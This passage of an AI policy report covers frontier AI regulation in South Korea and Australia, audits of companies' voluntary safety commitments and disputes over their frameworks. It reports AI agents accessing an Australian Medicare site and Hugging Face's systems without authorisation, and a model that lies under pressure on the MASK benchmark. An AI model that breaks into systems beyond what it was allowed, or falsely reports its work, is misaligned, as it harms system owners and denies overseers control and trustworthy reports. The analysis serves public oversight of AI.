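The act also provides for assessments of how a product affects basic rights, but companies only have to "make efforts" to do them. To encourage these assessments, the act directs public bodies to prefer products that have been assessed. A company that makes software for ranking CVs might therefore assess it to win a contract with a public hospital, but would have little reason to if it sold only to private employers. This incentive could work well in health care and education, where public bodies buy a lot of software.

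The act puts its duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that buys a CV ranker for its own recruitment probably counts as a user and has none of these duties, even though it decides whether anyone reads the rejected CVs. The EU, by contrast, requires a public hospital using such a tool to assess how it would affect applicants.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, fails to appoint a required representative in South Korea, or disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore first get an order, and could avoid the fine by obeying it. The government promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027, a year after the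 act took effect.

A grace period is reasonable for a law that applies to small companies as well as large ones. But the maximum fine will still be low when the grace period ends. For a frontier developer, the more serious threat is that the ministry can order it to suspend a service that earns far more than $20,000 a day.

### Australia's response to the Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026).

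The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, ordered by the government, concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's initial disclosure were inadequate, though the company cooperated well afterwards. It also criticises the government, whose officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for an incident like this one. Uncertainty about how novel the incident was delayed wider discussion of what it meant. The review considers the lack of preparation more important than the immediate damage.

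In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended stronger measures, including placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and requiring companies that train new models in Australia to give security agencies early access to them (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

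On 10 November Albanese announced new obligations for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six. Developers would have to:

- keep security controls in place while they build a model and once it is in use
- look for serious risks and manage them
- let independent evaluators test their models
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
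- publish their frameworks for safety and security
- revise their practices as standards change

This is close to the EU's Code of Practice in content, but it would be mandatory. Mandatory notification addresses the Medicare incident most directly. But a notification deadline would normally start when a developer discovers an incident, so it helps only if the developer monitors its models closely enough to notice one. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

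None of this is law yet. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the one on reporting is only to "consider" a mandatory scheme. Accepting it creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government said in July that it expected to introduce legislation on wider AI standards in early 2027, according to Information Age, and the new obligations are due to become part of those standards. But EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported in November that the government had set no date for the frontier rules.

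Parliament will have to decide which developers the law covers, since "the most technologically advanced models" is too vague without a threshold. It must also define a significant incident, set the reporting deadline and the penalties, and decide who chooses the evaluators. The obligations are meant for companies operating in Australia, so it isn't clear how the regulator would deal with a developer that sold nothing there but whose model broke into an Australian website.

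Australia's government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Hacking offences generally require intent, and OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional. The new offence could punish a company for inadequate precautions even if nobody there meant to break the law. It would give companies a much stronger incentive than South Korea's fines do, but it would also be harder to draft fairly, because experts still disagree about which precautions are adequate.

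Australia wants to attract the companies it plans to regulate. The review recommends encouraging them to set up research and training there, partly to increase the government's influence over them. That could work because a company with a large data centre in Australia has more to lose by ignoring the country's regulator. It could also make ministers reluctant to upset a major investor.

### Who does the assessing

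| System | Who makes the assessment | Must anyone outside the company agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| China, ethics review | The organisation's committee or an outside service | Yes, an expert panel for listed projects |
| China, registration of public AI services | The company, then the internet regulator | Yes, the regulator |
| South Korea, most powerful systems | The developer, which reports to the ministry | No |
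| South Korea, high-impact AI | The company offering the product | No |
| Australia, planned | The developer and independent evaluators | Not yet decided |

Suppose Larch's developer assumes, as before, that 20 criminal gangs a year will try to use the model against hospitals. In South Korea, the developer would choose that number, and officials might question it after reading the results. In China, a lawyer or an outside member of the ethics committee could question it before the work began, but most of the committee might have the same employer. In Australia, an evaluator could test Larch's safeguards independently but could not determine how many gangs would try to use the model.

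China's internet regulator has the clearest power to keep a product off the market, but it uses that power largely to control what chatbots say. Companies there have to register only when they offer a service to the public, so registration would also have come too late to prevent something like the Medicare incident if the agent was still in training. South Korea's safety duties and Australia's planned ones cover development, so they could apply early enough, though in South Korea the developer would still assess itself.

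## Have AI companies kept their commitments?

Most laws on frontier AI are less than two years old, and Australia doesn't have one yet. Companies have been making voluntary commitments to governments since July 2023, so researchers have had more time to check whether those were kept. Checking is difficult because a company can keep a promise without telling anyone, and it can reinterpret or rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient. A company that kept a promise might also have acted the same way without it.

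### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues did the most systematic check. They split the eight commitments that companies made to the White House into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. For example, the three indicators for the promise to protect model weights are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

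The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgements. Two researchers made every judgement independently and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so many of these judgements were evidently hard. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

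The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images, for instance with watermarks | 92% |
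| Reporting publicly on their models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The text lists Palantir among them, but the detailed results give it full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Red-teaming is perhaps the more surprising weakness, since it was the first commitment on the list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitment.

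### What the scores miss

The researchers gave no credit for anything a company hadn't disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore protect its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It would also have reason to say nothing, because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. The 17% therefore means that most companies gave the public no evidence either way about their security, not that they neglected it. Some evidence was apparently safe to publish, though, since at least one company met each of the three indicators.

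However, secrecy doesn't explain the low score on rewarding outsiders well, because a company that pays researchers to report flaws in its models has to tell them about the scheme for it to be used. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and most of them probably had no such scheme for their AI systems. Salesforce, for instance, counted its bug bounty as fulfilling the promise, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because the company didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI.

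Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made content, many of them simply because they didn't make audio or image models. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some child sexual exploitation there impossible to detect.

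The results therefore do not show that companies kept about half of their promises. The differences between companies are more informative, because the researchers applied the same rules to all of them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first seven companies' existing business better. This is plausible, because most of them were building the kind of model the White House had in mind.

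*MIT Technology Review* had reached a similar view on the first anniversary of the commitments, when it asked the original seven signatories what they had done and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found evidence of technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence that companies were sharing information or rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. It relied on the companies' brief answers, so it too could see only what they chose to reveal.

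### Who published a framework after Seoul?

Under the Seoul commitments, the 16 original signatories were to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. This commitment is much easier to check.

Most of the best-known developers published their promised safety frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, but several signatories were late or never published one. xAI produced a draft that month that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). By then they were about 16 months late. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may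 have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, but that wouldn't fulfil a promise to publish.

Other companies are probably in this position too. METR's 2025 comparison covered twelve companies' frameworks, and at least one of those companies, Magic, was not an original signatory. Unless METR overlooked some, at least five of the 16 original signatories had published no framework by then. No government penalised any of them, and a company that missed the deadline could still describe itself as a signatory. The institute's reviewers gave companies without a framework slightly higher grades for having signed such commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those companies' commitments as generic.

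The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. This is harder than publishing a framework, and outsiders can't easily check it because each company decides both what its thresholds mean and whether a model has reached them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, published in July, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six subjects. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company on the subjects they knew well, and they could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

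No company got higher than a C+ overall. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the subjects. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
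| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute both grades AI companies and campaigns on AI policy. It has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. When the index was released, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One reviewer runs Encode, the advocacy group now sponsoring California's two new AI bills. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that disagrees with that policy therefore loses credit, however carefully it tests its models.

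Mistral objected to the index for another reason, telling Axios that it penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a fair point about some of the indicators, but such a company can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral had promised to do.

The grades also cover much besides kept promises, including benchmark results, privacy, military work and each company's plans for superintelligence. Only a few indicators concern commitments to governments, so some of the specific findings are better evidence than the grades of whether companies do what they say.

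Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta had a policy of reasonable quality, but the reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. No other company revealed how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI drew criticism for a practice that others may share but don't mention.

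Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relied mainly on public information. It also surveyed the nine companies, and five replied. It acknowledges that it couldn't verify the companies' claims, and it didn't grade how well they protect model weights because they disclose so little about it.

Internal records can reveal problems that Wang and colleagues and the institute's reviewers could not have found in a safety framework. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

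### Four weaker promises to pause

The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. According to the reviewers, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one that depends partly on what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor is less careful, and Google DeepMind nullified the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The reviewers also mention backsliding by Meta but don't explain what changed.

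The evidence is therefore strongest for Anthropic and weakest for Meta. But the reviewers identify a problem with promises that depend on what competitors do. If each of four companies is allowed to relax its safeguards when another does, one careless company would free all four to do so.

A company with a weaker promise may still pause. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra in August 2026, a month after the index appeared. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

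According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These decisions count in the companies' favour, but they reflect what the companies chose to do at the time, and a written promise is most useful when a company's leaders would prefer to break it.

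### OpenAI and the "ambiguous" clause

Gallagher describes four cases in which a company's conduct appeared to conflict with its own framework. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such conflicts and wants stricter rules, so this is a critic's account, but it includes the companies' replies.

The first concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to limit the damage if a model acts against its developer's intentions. Safeguards against criminal misuse don't necessarily do that, because they focus on what users ask for.

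In the introduction to its safety report on the model, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that were also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the clause and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

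OpenAI's decision is hard to defend even if its interpretation is correct. A company that can't reliably measure an ability can't show that a model lacks it, and OpenAI has treated other models as having crossed a threshold for that reason. If the clause was badly drafted, OpenAI could have corrected the framework before releasing the model. Instead, it interpreted the rule in its own favour when the rule would have required extra work.

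Nothing suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex did any harm as a result. But later that year another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling it to, which is the sort of incident that safeguards against misalignment are meant to prevent.

### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's main model at the time.

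Google had committed in its *Frontier Safety Framework* to re-evaluate a model whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's organisation asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When asked again, Google added that it had done further safety tests and that the results supported the launch.

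Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public used a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it, while the company answered questions by pointing to tests of an older model.

Her inference is plausible but unproven. Deep Think spends extra computing time on each problem, so some of the difference between the two scores may come from the mode itself. But Google's two replies are hard to reconcile. If the old evaluations were sufficient, it isn't clear why the company would have run new ones, or why it didn't mention them in its first reply.

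Google may well have kept its promise. The commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, was to do evaluations, and Google says it did them. But nobody outside the company could confirm this when the product went on sale. If Google had published even a one-page summary of the additional tests on 12 February, there would have been little to argue about.

### xAI's honesty threshold

In a framework published in August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when it is pressured to do so.

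One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This makes some sense, since a programmer who wants a faster sorting function may never put the model in a situation that might lead it to lie. But Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater for a coding model than for a chatbot, because people let coding models act on their computers with little supervision. For example, a coding agent that falsely reports running a test could do real damage. xAI also could have included an exception a week earlier if it thought the limit should cover only conversational models.

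This is the clearest apparent breach of the four because anyone can compare 71.9 with 50. The institute's reviewers criticised xAI on similar grounds, finding that it had no procedure linking threshold breaches to release decisions.

xAI's next model in Gallagher's account, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (She calls this its "honesty rate" but also describes it as just below the threshold, so it is presumably the rate at which the model lied.) That was within the limit, though only barely. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move the result by a point or two. A framework with a safety margin, like the one that the EU's Code requires, would have treated 49% as a failure.

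The case also shows that a numerical promise can embarrass a company where a vaguer one, such as a promise to make its models "appropriately honest", would not. xAI's number made its conduct easy to check, but the number was lax, since it allowed a model to lie in almost half of the test's scenarios.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, issued in February 2026, no longer includes that promise.

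Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave the promise's effect on staff as a reason. If they concluded that a model had crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic would have to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

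Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard safety policies once they became inconvenient. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and in their view the investors and computing companies that pay for it won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that cares about safety would then have to behave much like one that doesn't, or lose the money it needs to compete. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

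Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously. If a rule requires a company to stop its main project after a "yes", the assessor has a reason to avoid an honest result and may keep looking for grounds to say "no". Removing the penalty would relieve that pressure, but so would having someone outside the company make the assessment, which would have kept both the honesty and the promise. Anthropic has instead expanded its published reports, and it requires external review only in narrow circumstances.

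Kaplan's argument is weaker as an excuse for withdrawing the promise. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment, and a unilateral pledge to pause has a purpose only if others might continue. He may still be right about what is best for the world, since a pause might have achieved little if less careful companies had taken Anthropic's place. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it was getting credit for its promise.

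Anthropic dropped the promise just as the promise was becoming more likely to apply. In the same month, the company admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the promise for this reason, although Karnofsky's account of the pressure suggests a connection.

Anthropic announced and explained the change to its policy and published the new text, and there is no public evidence that it had already reached the point at which it would have had to pause. In that respect, it behaved better than a company that keeps a rule but ignores it. But Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which rule out going ahead with a model that is too risky and make no exception for competition. Its current policy is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of that text, although Anthropic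 could argue that it still sets thresholds and still promises to delay its models in some circumstances.

Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate document to comply with California's SB 53, which meant the pause was never part of a legally binding framework. The separate document probably made less difference than she suggests, because SB 53 lets developers weaken their frameworks if they publish their reasons. Anthropic could therefore have removed the pause from a binding document almost as easily.

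Anthropic and OpenAI have since both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute notes that these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. Nobody has defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide. These conditions may never arise, so no company can be shown to have broken its promise.

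### Who could settle these disputes?

In all four cases, the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. OpenAI's critics had no one to appeal to before GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale, and anyone who doubted Google's account of Deep Think had no one to appeal to either.

An auditor could have helped in the cases of OpenAI, Google and xAI by interpreting OpenAI's clause without a stake in the answer, examining the records of Google's additional tests, and asking xAI where its framework exempted coding models. But an audit wouldn't have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause, since a company that rewrites its promise complies with the new version. Gallagher also notes that auditing achieves little if the rules lack substance.

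She would therefore no longer let the companies write the standards. In American financial reporting, an independent non-profit body writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a related arrangement for AI. The government would set the desired results, and private organisations licensed by it would compete to work out the technical methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued instead that technologists should take the lead, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

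Ball is probably right about the content of technical tests. But the four disputes were mostly about simpler matters, such as whether a clause covered a particular model or whether a company had done a test. A competent outsider could have answered most of those questions within a few days.

### The pledges of late 2026

Companies signed three more sets of commitments between September and December 2026. Nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept them, but we can judge whether anyone will be able to check. Wang and colleagues recommended that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggested that companies publish a progress report, for instance six months after signing.

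The Dumfries House Principles, which companies signed in early December, do worst by this standard. They grew out of a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III invited AI leaders. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that under the ten principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. Other principles concern fairness, prudence, human dignity and the environment.

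These are the kind of AI principles that companies were publishing in 2018. They may have some value as a public statement that the heads of rival companies can agree on, and LaCasse describes two months of negotiation with some robust debate. But nothing in his description could settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, and it isn't clear whether the principles bind the companies that signed them.

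The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is slightly more specific. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, but Google and Meta did not. The agreement includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

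The phrase "where appropriate" lets a company skip outside testing by deciding it isn't appropriate. The promise to share alerts is easier to check, at least afterwards. If another agent broke into a government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia, officials could ask whether the company had warned anyone and when. But the promise has no deadline, so a company that took three months to give a warning could still claim to have kept it.

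### Dates for the White House accord

The third pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, was at first as vague as the others but now has dates. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

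The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to prevent models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and to set up a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce it.

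Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves after the year's hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues observe that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, already had an outside firm check its compliance about once a year. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Trump promised the same day that the government wouldn't limit AI development.

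In early December the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
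| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to have met and checked compliance |

These promises are the easiest of the three sets to check. In January anyone will be able to see whether all six companies have announced a roadmap. The companies could also easily prove that they had hired an auditor by naming the firm. The deadline comes a year before Illinois's audit requirement starts, and it applies to Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as well as to the developers of the best-known models.

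The other items are weaker. A company with an existing safety team could meet the first deadline by renaming that team, without hiring anyone. "Minimum" standards could be very low, and a company that only has to "aim" to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking its commitment. The longer-term gap is in the audit. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and LaCasse adds that the consequences for a company that misses a deadline are unknown.

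A company could therefore sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, let the auditor examine very little, and truthfully report that it had met the deadline. To find out whether the promise meant anything, journalists and officials would have to ask what the auditor may inspect, whether that includes test results for unreleased models, and who will read the findings.

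## Do voluntary commitments change what companies do?

All six companies in the White House accord could keep their promise to hire outside auditors without every one of them changing its practices. Anthropic might meet the deadline by continuing its existing yearly check, while a company that had never had an outside audit would have to start.

A pledge has an effect only if a company does something it otherwise wouldn't have done. Nobody can observe what a signatory would have done without signing, so researchers compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign.

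### Comparing signatories with everyone else

Suppose ten AI developers pledge to let outsiders test all their new models, and ten others don't. In the year before the pledge, outsiders test 60% of the signatories' models and 20% of the others'. In the year after, they test 80% and 40%. Testing rose by 20 percentage points in both groups, perhaps because customers had started asking for it, so the pledge seems to have added nothing. A minister who compared only the 80% with the 40% might think the pledge had doubled outside testing, but the signatories were already more careful before they signed.

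Economists call this comparison of changes "difference-in-differences". It misleads if the two groups were already changing differently, so researchers often match similar companies first. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) used the earlier characteristics of polluting plants in Ohio to estimate how likely each was to join a state programme. They then compared plants that joined with plants that were about as likely to join but didn't.

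Few pairs of similar AI companies include one that signed voluntary commitments and one that did not. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, only Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, and neither is a close match for OpenAI or Google. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored better than the later ones. This is consistent with careful companies signing first, but 16 companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

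There is also little independent record of what AI developers did before they signed. They mostly began describing their safety tests at about the time they began making promises about them. American factories above a certain size, by contrast, have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they joined a voluntary program. The better evidence therefore comes from other industries.

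### Two promises to cut pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the chemical industry sank over the following years. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices and, like most AI safety frameworks, required companies to have procedures and goals but let each company decide how demanding the goals were. Companies assessed themselves, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

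In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tracked 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same business. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, so members of its self-regulation program could truthfully have reported great progress. But members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

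The companies that joined were also dirtier than others in their sectors. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had more to gain from a "smoke screen" that made members look alike. A simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories can therefore make a pledge look worse than it is when dirtier companies sign, as well as better than it is when more careful companies sign.

Responsible Care covered safety as well as pollution, and there is evidence that its members had fewer accidents, though estimates of the reduction differ more than fourfold. One plausible reason for the contrast between accidents and pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

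In 2005 the association began to require certification by an outside body. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that this made no statistical difference to how fast members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants. The result gives reason to doubt that outside audits would make AI pledges more effective, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without making it choose a stricter goal.

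In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency began a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They got publicity and certificates, and faced no penalty even if they dropped out. The agency announced that the country had reached the final goal a year early, but it had measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. Companies could therefore take credit for reductions they had already made.

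Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined the EPA's 33/50 program. Some of the plants had also made their own commitments, but these were not linked to the fall in releases. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, however, found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster.

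The choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement. Vidovic and Khanna looked only at companies that had signed. Their method would miss the effect if a head office told all its plants to cut pollution, including those that had made no commitment of their own. Researchers have argued over 33/50 for more than a decade, even with thousands of plants and legally required data to work from, so research on 20 AI companies is unlikely to give a quick answer.

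### Banks and climate targets

The Net Zero Banking Alliance, formed in 2021, asked more of its members than Responsible Care did. Banks that joined promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. They had to set targets for particular industries within 18 months, report on their progress, and have a third party validate the targets within four years.

Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used confidential European Central Bank records covering 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined. Again, the companies that signed were more involved in the problem than those that didn't. The members were much larger than other banks, and mining made up 1.39% of their global lending, compared with 0.47% for the rest.

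Sastry and colleagues compared how lending to the targeted industries changed at member banks and at other banks, relative to lending to other industries. They found no sign that members had cut back, and their main estimate rules out a reduction of more than 2.6%. Members didn't increase their funding of renewable power projects any faster than other banks. Their borrowers were also no more likely than others to set climate targets or reduce their emissions, as they might have been if members had kept lending to polluters but pressed them to improve.

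The members did benefit, as their environmental, social and governance ratings, which some investors use to choose shares, rose by more than half a grade on average. Rating agencies raised these scores before it was known whether the banks would act. The banks may still do so, since their first targets are for 2030 and the study covers only the first few years.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, looked at targets that had already expired. They found 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020:

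| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Never reported the result | 320 | 31% |

The 61% doesn't show that targets work, because the study didn't compare these companies with similar ones that set no targets. News outlets reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. On average, the companies that missed their targets suffered no detectable fall in their share price, media coverage or environmental ratings, but companies' coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

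Some companies with unreported targets had replaced them with more ambitious ones. Still, where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from emissions data, 63% of the companies with unreported targets would have missed them. A company that expected to miss its target had good reason to stop mentioning it, because journalists wrote about failures only when companies admitted them.

### Does a code of ethics change an engineer's decision?

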